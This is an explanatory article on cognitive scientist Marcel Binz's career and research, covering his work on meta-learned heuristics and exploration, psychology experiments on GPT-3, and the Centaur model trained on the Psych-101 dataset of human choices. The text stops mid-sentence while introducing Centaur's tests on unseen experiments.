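# Marcel Binz: training, research and career from Tübingen to Helmholtz Munich and back

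## Who is Marcel Binz, and how was he trained?

Marcel Binz is a German cognitive scientist who uses machine learning to model how people think and uses psychology experiments to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His best-known work is Centaur, a language model that he and his colleagues trained further on ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments, according to Helmholtz's profile *Marcel Binz*. In October 2026 he started his own research group, Core Cognition, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, the town where he had begun his studies fourteen years earlier. The institute announced the launch on 29 October.

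| Dates | Degree or post | Place | Adviser or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | B.Sc. in cognitive science | University of Tübingen | Sebastian Otte |
| 2015–2018 | M.Sc. in machine learning | KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Stockholm | Florian Pokorny |
| June–December 2016 | Research internship | Facebook, San Francisco | |
| 2018–2021 | Doctorate in psychology, defended 20 April 2021 | University of Marburg | Dominik Endres |
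| September–December 2019 | Research visit | Harvard University | Samuel Gershman |
| February 2021–November 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher | Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen | Eric Schulz |
| From December 2023 | Research scientist and deputy head | Institute for Human-Centered AI, Helmholtz Munich | Eric Schulz |
| From October 2026 | Group leader | Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen | |

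Binz wrote his bachelor's thesis on electroencephalography (EEG) signals, which are recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. He looked for patterns in them with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time while keeping a summary of the earlier steps. His CV also lists a 2015 workshop paper on the subject, written with Otte and A. Zell. Recurrent networks later became central to his doctoral research.

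Around the same time, he worked on a Super Mario agent with Martin Butz, who employed him as a research assistant in Tübingen from April to August 2015. The project aimed to create game characters that act on their own motives, learn, and hold conversations. *Mario Lives!*, a film about the project, won the 2015 video competition of the AAAI, an American artificial intelligence association. Butz, Binz and four others published a conference paper on the agents the following year. In Stockholm, Binz moved to a robotics division, where he wrote his master's thesis, *Learning Goal-Directed Behaviour*.

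Binz then moved to Marburg. In his doctoral thesis, *Principles of Human Learning*, Binz (2021) recalls that he had already lined up a position in another lab but did not like the conditions there and switched at the last minute. He credits Endres with giving him the freedom to follow his own interests. He also writes that Gershman, who hosted him at Harvard for three months on a German Academic Exchange Service scholarship, "greatly shaped" how he thinks about psychology. During that visit he met Schulz, who employed him for the following years.

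### Some basic concepts

A cognitive model is a theory of a mental process written as an algorithm. This format forces the theorist to be exact and produces predictions that anyone can compare with what people do. For instance, a model of how someone picks a film has to specify which facts about the film it uses, how it combines them, and how likely each choice is as a result.

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn from examples in its input without any change to them. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually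 produce the French translation.

Meta-learning is training a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. The network's weights change slowly over thousands or millions of practice tasks. They are then frozen, and the network learns a new task through changes in its internal activity as it processes each example. This fast learning is also in-context learning, which does not require a language model. The networks in Binz's thesis were small and used no text. In a later grant proposal, *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, Binz describes the thesis as a framework linking meta-learning and in-context learning to human cognition.

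### Three principles of learning

In his thesis, Binz tries to find a minimal set of principles from which all human behaviour derives, which he calls "a gigantic task" and does not claim to have completed. He proposes three principles: people learn to make good inferences in new situations (generalization), the way they learn fits their environment (adaptation), and they use short, simple learning algorithms (simplicity). The last two go back to the psychologist Herbert Simon, who compared the mind's limits and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

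Binz concedes that each of these principles is uncontroversial on its own. His contribution was to build algorithms that follow all of them and test how well those algorithms explain human behavior. Meta-learning covers generalization and adaptation, since training on tasks from one environment produces a learner suited to new tasks from that environment. To meet the simplicity principle, he penalized the learner's description length, the number of bits needed to write the algorithm down.

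He applied the approach to several kinds of learning. One chapter covers order effects, where people's final beliefs depend on the order in which they see the same evidence. Another shows that, on a gambling task with two options, a version for learning from rewards produces a range of exploration strategies resembling the differences between people. The chapter on heuristics went furthest, because it included new experiments. It grew out of a 2019 conference paper with Endres, *Where do heuristics come from?*, and appeared in *Psychological Review* in 2022.

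### The puzzle of heuristics

A heuristic is a simple strategy that ignores part of the available information. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, by Binz, Gershman and colleagues, begins with a choice between two films. Movie A has the higher rating on a website you trust, while Movie B has a known director and an Oscar. You know from experience that the rating is the best guide. One-reason decision-making uses only the rating, so you watch A. Equal weighting counts the points in favour of each film, so you watch B, which wins two to one. Both strategies differ from the textbook answer, which is to weight each attribute by its importance and add everything up.

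Such shortcuts do surprisingly well. In a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems, a one-reason rule performed as well on average as logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It was much less clear whether people use them. Participants tended towards one-reason rules when getting information took time, money or an effort of memory, but when it took none of these, most studies found that people combined several attributes.

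A deeper problem with the theory was that psychologists spoke of an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics without specifying when people use each one. Newell and colleagues had complained in 2003 that the approach "looks dangerously like becoming unfalsifiable". No one could fully explain where the heuristics came from, either. Theories that build strategies from small computational steps easily produced one-reason rules but struggled to produce equal weighting, while a theory based on Bayesian inference, the statistically correct way to update beliefs, had the opposite problem.

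### A learner with a limit on its length

Binz and colleagues studied the paired-comparison task, of which the film choice is an example. Two options each have a list of numerical features, and one option is better on some hidden criterion. The decision-maker picks one, hears which was right, and goes on to the next pair, for ten rounds. The hidden value of an option is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise. If x stands for the features of A minus those of B, and w for the weights, then

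P(A is better) = Φ( w · x / (√2 σ) )

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Nobody tells the decision-maker what w is. An ideal observer would infer it from the feedback by Bayesian inference. In this notation the heuristics are simply two special guesses about w: (1, 0, 0, 0) for one-reason decisions and (1, 1, 1, 1) for equal weighting.

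They replaced the ideal observer with a recurrent network. After each round, the network takes in the features and the correct answer and estimates every weight, with a degree of uncertainty. They trained it for a million steps on batches of 32 randomly generated tasks, each with new weights, and then froze its parameters.

Left at that, the network comes close to the ideal observer and weighs everything. So they added the charge for description length. The network's parameters Θ fully specify the learning algorithm, which means that the cost of writing down the algorithm is the cost of writing down Θ. To measure it, they gave the network a probability distribution over parameters, q(Θ; Λ), where Λ holds the numbers that training adjusts, and calculated how far it departs from a fixed starting distribution p(Θ). Training then minimises

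L(Λ) = E[ Σₜ −log p(cₜ₊₁ | xₜ₊₁, λₜ, Θ) ] + β · KL[ q(Θ; Λ) ‖ p(Θ) ]

The first term measures performance and is small when the network gives high probability to the right answers. In it, c is the correct answer in the next round, x the features, and λ the network's current estimate of the weights. The sum runs over the ten rounds, and E averages over tasks and over draws of Θ. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the description length, and β sets how strongly each bit is penalized. At β = 0, length is not penalized. As β rises, the starting distribution pushes unnecessary connections to zero, leaving a sparser network.

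They named the result bounded meta-learned inference, or BMI. It is an instance of resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make the best use of limited mental resources. Many such theories treat thinking time or memory for the stimuli as the limited resource, whereas BMI limits the memory used to store the procedure that works out which strategy to use.

A small example with made-up numbers shows what follows. Suppose the feature differences between A and B are +2, −1, −1 and −1.

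- **Known ranking.** The features always appear in order of importance, but each may count for or against an option. A short algorithm does well by learning about the first feature and dropping the rest. Once feedback has shown that high values of that feature win, the weights are near (1, 0, 0, 0). The sum is 2, and the model picks A.
- **Known direction.** The order is random, but every feature counts in an option's favour. Now the cheap solution is (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum is 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the model picks B.
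- **Neither.** No shortcut is safe, and the network has to estimate each weight from feedback. It might arrive at (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.1), which gives 1.8 and a choice of A, with the second feature contributing most.

All three cases use the same architecture and objective and differ only in the practice tasks. To check that trained networks behave this way, Binz and colleagues measured how unequal the weights were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income. It is 0 when all four weights have the same size and 0.75 when one feature has all the weight. With β at 0.01, the coefficients were close to the maximum in the ranking environment, close to zero in the direction environment, and spread over the whole range in the third. Networks with no penalty for length tended to use the heuristics in the first rounds, then gradually shifted to weighing several features. Producing a heuristic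 therefore required both familiarity with an environment and the limit.

### Three experiments with aliens

These simulations predict when people should use which strategy, and Binz and colleagues tested the predictions on Marburg students. They presented the task as a sports competition between aliens so that the features would mean nothing to the participants beforehand. In each study, a participant completed 30 tasks of ten rounds each. In each round, they looked at numerical attributes of two aliens and pressed a button for the likely winner. All the information was free and visible.

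| What participants knew | Participants | Features | Correct choices | Strategy that fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 28 | 4 | 68.25% | One reason, for 23 of 28 |
| Direction | 24 | 4 | 73.85% | Equal weighting, for 24 of 24 |
| Neither | 23 | 4 | 57.14% | BMI for 9 of 23, equal weighting for 6 |
| Neither, easier version | 27 | 2 | 71.59% | BMI, for 22 of 27 |

The first two results are striking because evidence for one-reason decisions had come mostly from experiments that charged for information. In those two studies, BMI and the expected heuristic make largely the same predictions, so Binz and colleagues first compared the heuristics with other rivals person by person and added BMI afterwards. BMI also outperformed the heuristics on the pooled data. In the ranking study, it could also account for people who used more than one feature. In the direction study, its advantage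 came from the first round, because people who know that higher values are better can choose sensibly before any feedback. BMI captures this, unlike the equal-weighting model.

Response times offer a partly independent check. In all three main studies, people whom a shorter algorithm described better also tended to answer faster, and the correlation was moderate but statistically significant.

The third prediction has the weakest support. In the original version with four features, only 14 of the 23 participants did better than chance, and Binz and colleagues could not tell from the data which strategy they used. They moved that study to an appendix and ran an easier one with two features. Most participants in the new study combined both features, as predicted, but the third condition now differs from the first two in difficulty as well as in what participants knew. The ideal observer also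 did not use the hints about ranking or direction that participants had received, which made it easier to outperform, as Binz and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. This problem is smaller than it looks, because BMI with β at zero learns to use the hints and the fitting procedure allowed for that version.

### What the model leaves open

In 1999, Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, leading advocates of heuristics, objected to this whole style of theory. They argued that finding the best strategy under constraints can take as much computation as finding the best answer outright, which makes it an odd way to describe a mind with limited resources. Binz and colleagues answer that BMI does the computationally demanding optimisation beforehand, during meta-learning, and that within a task the network only runs forward.

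It's a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the slow stage, which the theory barely describes. The meta-learning might happen through evolution, a person's own experience, or both. The participants did not improve from one task to the next, which fits the idea that they already had their strategies when they arrived, although half an hour of alien sports is a short time to look for change.

BMI also doesn't explain how a person recognises which environment they are in. Binz and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, so the researcher picks the matching network in the simulations, while participants in the laboratory learned which environment they were in from the instructions. The researchers present the model as the first to explain both how strategies arise and how people select among them, but the claim about selection looks weaker.

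The researchers made up the practice tasks, drawing the weights from a normal distribution and setting the noise so that an ideal observer would be right 85% of the time by the tenth round. It is unknown whether everyday decisions look like that, and the paper proposes building the training set from real decision problems instead. To predict which strategy a new kind of environment will favour, someone also has to train a network on it and look at the weights.

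### Early awards

Binz won a school prize for mathematics in 2010 and a best-poster award at the EuroCogSci conference in 2019. In 2022 he received a more important award from the German Cognitive Science Society, the Gesellschaft für Kognitionswissenschaft. The University of Marburg reported in *“Best Publication Award” for Dr. Marcel Binz* (2022) that the award was for the heuristics paper alone. His curriculum vitae lists it as "Best Publication Award 2018–2022". The years come from the society's call for entries, *GK Best Publication Award (2018-2022)*, which offered €250 and was open to papers from May 2018 onwards by students and recent doctoral graduates. The society's conference page, *KogWis 2022* (2022), confirms the award and lists a second paper under the same heading, by David Hoppe and Constantin Rothkopf, on how people learn to time their eye movements.

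## What did he study with Eric Schulz at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen?

Binz joined Eric Schulz's group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in February 2021, two months before he defended his doctorate, and stayed until November 2023. The group, called Computational Principles of Intelligence, studied learning in people and machines. Binz first returned to a topic from his thesis, how people explore. By the summer of 2022, he and Schulz were running psychology experiments on a language model.

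He also worked with Ishita Dasgupta, Jane Wang and Matthew Botvinick at Google DeepMind. Dasgupta had already published with Schulz on how a very small neural network reproduces human errors in reasoning about probabilities. Wang and Botvinick had helped develop meta-reinforcement learning, which applies meta-learning to tasks with rewards. In Tübingen, Binz worked with the doctoral students Akshay Jagadish and Julian Coda-Forno. He, Schulz and others, including the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan, wrote a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning.

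### How people explore

In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, Binz and Schulz asked why people explore the way they do. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, can go back to a favourite or explore by trying a new place that might be better. Psychologists study this kind of choice with bandit tasks, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown average payouts and sees only what the chosen machine pays. The best possible strategy is usually too hard to compute, so researchers have devised simpler ones.

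They built on a formula by Samuel Gershman, Binz's former host at Harvard, which has the main strategies as special cases:

P(machine 1) = Φ( w₁ · V + w₂ · RU + w₃ · V / TU )

Here V is the difference between the two machines' estimated payouts, RU is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and TU is the total uncertainty. Boltzmann exploration uses only the first term, so it favours the machine with the higher estimated payout, with some randomness. An upper confidence bound (UCB) strategy adds the second term, a bonus for the less familiar machine. Thompson sampling uses only the third term, so its choices become more random as total uncertainty grows.

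Suppose machine 1 has an estimated payout of 4 with an uncertainty of 1, and machine 2 has an estimated payout of 2 with an uncertainty of 3. With each active weight set to 1, Boltzmann exploration picks machine 1 about 98% of the time, Thompson sampling 74% and UCB 50%. UCB is called directed exploration because it gives extra weight to the less familiar option, while the other two explore at random.

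Binz and Schulz trained a recurrent network to collect as much reward as possible across many bandit tasks while keeping its description length below a set limit. They programmed none of these strategies into it. Networks with very short descriptions behaved like noisy Boltzmann explorers. Those allowed longer descriptions behaved more like Thompson sampling, and those with the longest added a small bonus for uncertainty.

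The researchers then compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 two-machine tasks of ten choices each. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The networks scored 5,563, while Gershman's full formula, the best of the rivals, scored 6,159. The networks also best described 32 of the 44 participants.

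### Brain lesions and adolescence

If description length represents a real mental resource, people with less of it should behave like the smaller networks. Researchers cannot shorten a person's algorithm at will, so Binz and Schulz used two existing studies to test this.

In the first, from 1994, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Participants made 100 choices among four options. Two gave 100 points every time but had irregular penalties averaging 125 per turn, for a net loss of 25. The other two gave 50 points, with penalties averaging 25, for a net gain of 25. Healthy people learned to prefer the second pair, but the patients kept choosing the first and did worse than chance.

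Networks with a short description length made the same mistake. Binz and Schulz argue that the steady payout is easier to learn than the irregular penalty, so a learner with few resources picks up the payout and misses the penalty. This accounts for the puzzling finding that the patients did worse than someone choosing at random. However, the networks matched the patients' overall pattern of choices, which does not show that the lesion shortened anything like an algorithm.

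The second study, by Leah Somerville and colleagues, measured exploration in 147 people aged 12 to 28. It used the horizon task, in which each game has four forced choices followed by either one or six free choices. Exploring helps only if later choices can use what was learned. Older participants were better at saving directed exploration for the longer games, but random exploration did not change with age. The networks showed the same pattern as their description length grew.

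However, the effect in the networks was only about half as large as in people. Binz and Schulz suspected that participants expected noisier payouts than they got, so they retrained the networks with 50% more noise. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so something else must also change during adolescence.

### Meta-learning as a research programme

Bayesian models of the mind can learn from very little data because they start with explicit prior knowledge, but a researcher has to write that knowledge down. Neural networks are more flexible, but an untrained one has no useful prior knowledge. In *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2024), Binz, Schulz, Jagadish, Dasgupta and the two other DeepMind researchers argued that meta-learning combines the strengths of both. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes major articles with critical commentaries, accepted the paper in November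 2023, Binz's last month in the Tübingen post.

Their running example is a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. If average lengths across species have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species average with a standard deviation of 2 cm, Bayesian inference predicts about 13.8 cm. This is below the sample average of 14.3 cm because the prior pulls the estimate towards 10 cm.

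A theorem from 1975 explains how a network can learn to do the same:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = argmax over q of E[ log q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ]

The left side is the Bayesian prediction for the next length, given those seen so far. On the right, q is any rule for making predictions, and its score is the log of the probability it gave to the length that came next. E averages that score over all the species the biologist might meet. According to the theorem, no rule has a higher average score than Bayesian inference. So training a neural network q to score higher on thousands of simulated species, which supply the prior, moves its predictions towards the Bayesian ones.

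One practical advantage is that the modeller needs only examples, not a formula for the prior. A well-known Bayesian model of how people learn relationships between quantities assumed that 98.8% of such relationships are linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% of another kind. The model worked, but nobody knows the real frequencies. A meta-learned model could instead train on a collection of real relationships. Researchers can also limit the network's complexity, as Binz had done in his work on heuristics, or build in features of the brain.

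Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network provides no formula to inspect, that it must be retrained whenever the assumptions change, and that training is not guaranteed to find the Bayesian solution. In simple cases like the insects, they could check that the network came close to that solution.

### The objections

Calderan and Visalli (2024), in *Challenges of meta-learning and rational analysis in large worlds*, disputed the claim about priors, arguing that someone has to choose the training tasks and that this choice needs as much justification as a Bayesian prior. They pointed out that some Bayesian methods also learn their priors from data or work without an explicit likelihood, the formula for how probable each observation is. They also argued that a model that needs retraining whenever its environment changes is poorly suited to explaining how people handle the unexpected.

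Binz and colleagues agreed that their models have priors, but replied that needing samples is a much weaker requirement than needing a formula, because researchers can collect samples. In one project, Jagadish, Coda-Forno, Binz and others asked a language model to generate realistic classification problems and trained a network on them. The network reproduced many known effects in how people learn categories. This is a good answer to where training tasks come from, although it moves part of the problem to the language model, because someone still has to check that the problems it generates are realistic. Binz and colleagues did not address the point about retraining in their reply.

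Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, from neuroscience. In *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, they called the networks black boxes with "immense numbers of free parameters" that reveal little about the brain and are hard to prove wrong. They preferred a model whose parts correspond to known brain regions and chemical signals, with learning restricted to a few settings.

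Binz and colleagues answered that the parameters are not free in the usual sense, because training sets them to do well at a task, not to match human data. Each model therefore makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. They conceded that the framework as a whole is harder to refute, but said a framework is meant to generate useful theories. Their point about parameters is right, but it doesn't answer the charge of opacity, and their own article had named the lack of interpretability as perhaps the approach's biggest drawback.

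Binz and his co-authors were surprised that no commentator had discussed the similarities between meta-learning and language-model training. They considered a large language model a special case of a meta-learned model, with the internet as its training distribution. Their article had also suggested addressing the black-box problem by treating such a system as a participant in a psychology experiment, which Binz and Schulz had already tried with GPT-3.

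### GPT-3 in the psychology laboratory

Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020. Their paper, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and examined the model's largest version, Davinci. They argued that ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model solves a task, while psychology experiments can reveal how. They compared their approach to the investigation of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to the people watching.

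Binz and Schulz started by giving GPT-3 twelve vignettes, which are short written problems from famous studies. In the Linda problem, people read a description of an outspoken, politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, but most people choose it, and so did GPT-3.

GPT-3 answered six of the twelve correctly, and the researchers classed all twelve answers as human-like. That category was broad, since it included every correct answer and every common mistake. GPT-3's correct answer to Wason's card problem, for instance, counted as human-like even though most people get the problem wrong.

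The more revealing results came when they changed the wording.

| Problem | Answer to the original | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabs: 85% are green and 15% blue; what colour was the one in the accident? | Roughly correct | Ask how likely it is that the cab was black | 20% |
| Cards showing A, K, 4 and 7: which must you turn to test a rule about vowels and even numbers? | A and 7, correct | List the cards as 4, 7, A, K | A and K, wrong |
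| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball | Ball costs $0.10, the common error (it costs $0.05) | Say that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat | $0.10 again |
| Two of four pills are deadly; would the man have died without pill B? | Correct | Replace the pills with objects that switch on a machine | Some answers wrong, with contradictory explanations |

A person might miss the odd wording about the bat, but would be unlikely to give a one-in-five chance that a cab was black in a city where the cabs are green or blue. GPT-3's answers to the changed problems suggest that it relied partly on familiar text. Its training data came from the internet and books, where the original problems and their usual answers appear often. Binz made the same point about the Linda problem in the institute's press release, Jahns (2023), *GPT-3's Artificial Intelligence from a Psychologist’s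 Point of View*, saying that the model "may happen to know what people typically reply to this question".

### Four experiments with fresh material

To avoid memorised answers, Binz and Schulz used experiments with prompts that a program could generate. The program wrote out the instructions and the situation, and GPT-3 completed the text with a choice. In tasks with several rounds, the program added each choice and its outcome to the prompt for the next round, so GPT-3 had to learn in context from the record of earlier rounds.

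**Decision-making.** GPT-3 chose between two gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems. Davinci did better than chance but worse than people, while three smaller versions did no better than chance. Davinci also showed three of six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. It preferred guaranteed outcomes to slightly better risky ones, changed its choice when the same gamble appeared as a loss instead of a gain, and gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities. The bias test reused Kahneman and Tversky's well-known problem pairs, so the worry about training data applies here too.

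To test information search, the researchers next gave GPT-3 the horizon task from the adolescence study, in which a player chooses between two slot machines in a casino. They measured regret, the expected payout a player gives up by not choosing the better machine. GPT-3's average regret was 2.72 and people's was 3.24, so the model did better overall.

GPT-3 made its choices quite differently from people. When people have seen one machine three times and the other only once, they try the less familiar machine more often if six choices remain than if only one does. GPT-3 did not, so it showed no sign of directed exploration. Its choices were somewhat random, but no more so in long games than in short ones, and it seemed to ignore how many choices remained. In long games, GPT-3 started with lower regret but people improved more, as one would expect if people gave up some reward early on for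 information they could use later. A benchmark that recorded only the score would have ranked GPT-3 above people without revealing these differences.

The June 2022 preprint, also titled *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, adds that the model strongly favoured the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggest that this preference comes partly from the model's training, because a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

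In the two-step task, a player takes a spaceship to one of two planets and trades with an alien there for treasure. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time. If the player chooses planet X, lands on Y by accident and finds treasure, a habitual learner picks X again because that choice came before the reward. A deliberative learner, which has a model of the task, picks Y because that choice is more likely to lead back to the treasure. People mix the two approaches.

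Over 200 runs of 20 rounds, GPT-3 behaved like the second learner. After an accidental landing, it was less likely to repeat its choice if it had found treasure and more likely to if it had not. Binz and Schulz called this a deliberate approach, which may overstate the finding. Wang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a small meta-learned network produces the same pattern, and Pesnot-Lerousseau and Summerfield argued in *Quo vadis, planning?* (2024), their commentary on the meta-learning article, that such behaviour does not require explicit planning.

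The last experiment tested causal reasoning, specifically the difference between seeing and doing. GPT-3 read a description of 20 wine casks containing mixtures of substances A, B and C. In one version, A causes both B and C, so finding B in a cask is evidence that A and C are there too, but adding B by hand is not. In the other version, B causes A and A causes C, so B makes C more likely whether it is found or added. People's answers reflect the difference between finding B and adding it.

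GPT-3 gave the same predictions for both versions. Some were correct for the first version, but probably by accident, since the description of what caused what didn't affect its answers.

### Did the wording matter here too?

Binz and Schulz repeated three of the four experiments, all but the causal one, with different prompts. They tried twelve versions of the gambles, with different currencies, labels and questions. GPT-3 beat chance in ten of them but stayed below human level. In the horizon task, it beat people in eleven of twelve versions. When investment funds replaced the slot machines, it avoided the less familiar option even more, but only with the original option labels. When the two-step task used a story about a musician on a flying carpet, one of the two signs of learning with a model of the task remained, but the other was no longer statistically significant.

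These results were much steadier than those from the vignettes. Generating the prompts also ensured that the particular sequences of rewards were not in GPT-3's training data. That data could still have included descriptions of the tasks, which are standard in psychology, but a description of a bandit task does not show which machine gives the higher reward in a particular game.

Binz and Schulz argued that GPT-3 lacked directed exploration and failed at causal reasoning because it had learned passively from text, whereas people learn by asking questions and acting on the world. They concluded that active interaction would be crucial for fully matching human cognition, though they thought larger models might also reason more reliably. Their experiments did not compare a passive learner with an active one, so they cannot settle whether this explanation is correct.

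Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) praised the study as a first step in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal, but wished it had explained why GPT-3 succeeded and failed when it did. They also noted that psychologists have run such experiments on people for over a century and still have a long way to go. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) returned to the training-data problem in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, since human-like answers might come from similar mental processes or from repeating human text.

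### From one model to a field

GPT-3 is now outdated, and its scores don't show what current models can do, but researchers kept using the method. In September 2023 Schulz won €1.5 million from the European Research Council to study language models with experiments from psychology, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *ERC Starting Grant for Eric Schulz to investigate self-learning AI systems* (2023). *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), which Binz, Schulz and Wang co-wrote, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed best practices for them.

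*CogBench* (2024) turned the idea into a standard test. It uses ten measures of behaviour from seven classic experiments on learning and decision-making to compare more than 35 language models with people. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2, so researchers could now compare models with each other as well as with people.

Later work has moved into other parts of psychology. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between how language models describe their own personality and how they behave, which is another reason to give models tasks instead of relying on written questions. It still lists contaminated training data among the field's concerns, and it recommends combining behavioural experiments with studies of how models work internally. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) extends the comparison to mentalization,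 the ability to work out what others think and feel. It cites a paper reporting that language models show stronger cognitive biases than people in moral decisions.

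## What did he build at Helmholtz Munich, and how was it received?

In December 2023 Schulz became director of the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre for environmental health, and Binz moved there with him. The institute combines cognitive science, machine learning and neuroscience to study human and artificial intelligence, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Eric Schulz*. Binz's CV lists him as research scientist and deputy head, and BBC Science Focus also called him deputy head. In a notice from September 2026, the month he left, the institute called him a postdoctoral researcher. Both titles may be right if deputy head was his role in the institute and postdoctoral researcher his employment grade.

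His main project there was Centaur. Most theories in psychology cover one kind of behaviour, such as choosing between gambles, but Binz told The New York Times (2025) that "we want to understand the human mind as a whole".

### A first version with two experiments

GPT-3 had outperformed people at a slot-machine game but did not explore as they do. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) asked whether training language models on human choices could make them behave more like people. They wrote the paper in Tübingen and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

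They started from LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and did not change its weights. For each choice, they gave it a text containing everything the participant knew at that point and recorded the numbers its final layer produced. They fitted a logistic regression to turn those numbers into a probability for each option. They called the result CENTaUR, after the mythical creature that is half human.

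To score it, they used negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable a model finds the choices people made. Averaged over N choices, it is

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(choice the person made)

If a model gives the left of two buttons a probability of 80%, its score for that choice is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the person presses left and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when the person presses right. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives both buttons 50% scores 0.69, so a confident mistake scores much worse than an even guess.

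The 2023 paper reports sums over all choices, so its numbers are large:

| Data | CENTaUR | Specialised cognitive model | LLaMA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between gambles | 48,002 | 49,448 | 96,249 |
| Horizon task | 25,969 | 29,043 | 46,211 |

In simulated horizon games, CENTaUR also showed the directed exploration that GPT-3 had lacked. But its lead over the specialised model on that task, Gershman's exploration formula, depended heavily on how the models were fitted. The formula initially used one set of parameters for all 60 participants. When Binz and Schulz let both models vary from person to person, the gap shrank from about 3,070 to about 240.

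The most important result for Centaur came from a third task, in which people chose between an option described in words and one with a list of past outcomes. Binz and Schulz trained one model on both datasets and tested it on this task. It scored 4,521 (lower is better), compared with 5,978 for random guessing and 6,308 for LLaMA alone. Like people, it relied mostly on the described option. They suggested that with enough training tasks, such a model should in principle generalise to any other task.

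### Psych-101

That required far more data, so Binz started and led a collaboration of more than 40 researchers, from institutions including Princeton, New York University, Google DeepMind and several Max Planck institutes. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on Centaur.

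They picked experiments that had public data on every choice and that they could turn into text without losing much information. They then transcribed the experiments by hand, keeping close to the original instructions. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. One example begins with instructions to choose repeatedly between four options, labelled L, G, O and U, and to win as many points as possible. Each line after that records a choice and its payoff: L for 84 points, G for 90, O for 53, U for 24, then G again for 92. Double angle brackets mark the participant's choices.

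The format excludes anything that is hard to put into words. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that the data lean towards learning and decision-making, come mostly from Western, educated participants, and usually leave out participant details such as age and personality.

### Training on the choices alone

For Centaur, they fine-tuned a newer Meta model, Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters. They kept its original weights frozen and added small trainable components called low-rank adapters. In each layer,

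Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂

Here X is the layer's input, Y its output and W the frozen weights. L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, and α sets how much they contribute to the output. Their shape gives them far fewer entries than W. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for example, W would have a million entries, while L₁ (1,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 1,000) would have 16,000 in total. In Centaur, the adapters add only 0.15% to the number of parameters.

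The training error covered only the participants' responses, which were marked with angle brackets, so Centaur learned to predict what people do rather than to complete the instructions or guess the payoffs. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and further training led to overfitting.

### How well did it predict people?

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a collection of 14 specialised models. This means Centaur gave people's actual responses a geometric mean probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

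According to the paper, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The full table in the preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), *Centaur*, is a little less favourable. It groups the experiments into 40 types, 32 of which have a specialised model for comparison. Centaur did worse than that model on two of them, the horizon task (0.40 against 0.36) and, narrowly, grammar judgement.

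The comparison also favoured Centaur because it could adjust to each participant using the earlier choices in the transcript, whereas each specialised model had a single set of parameters for everyone. Binz and colleagues checked how much this mattered in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later rewards. Without the earlier choices, Centaur only matched the specialised models.

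Predicting new participants in familiar experiments is the easier test. Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were not in the training data:

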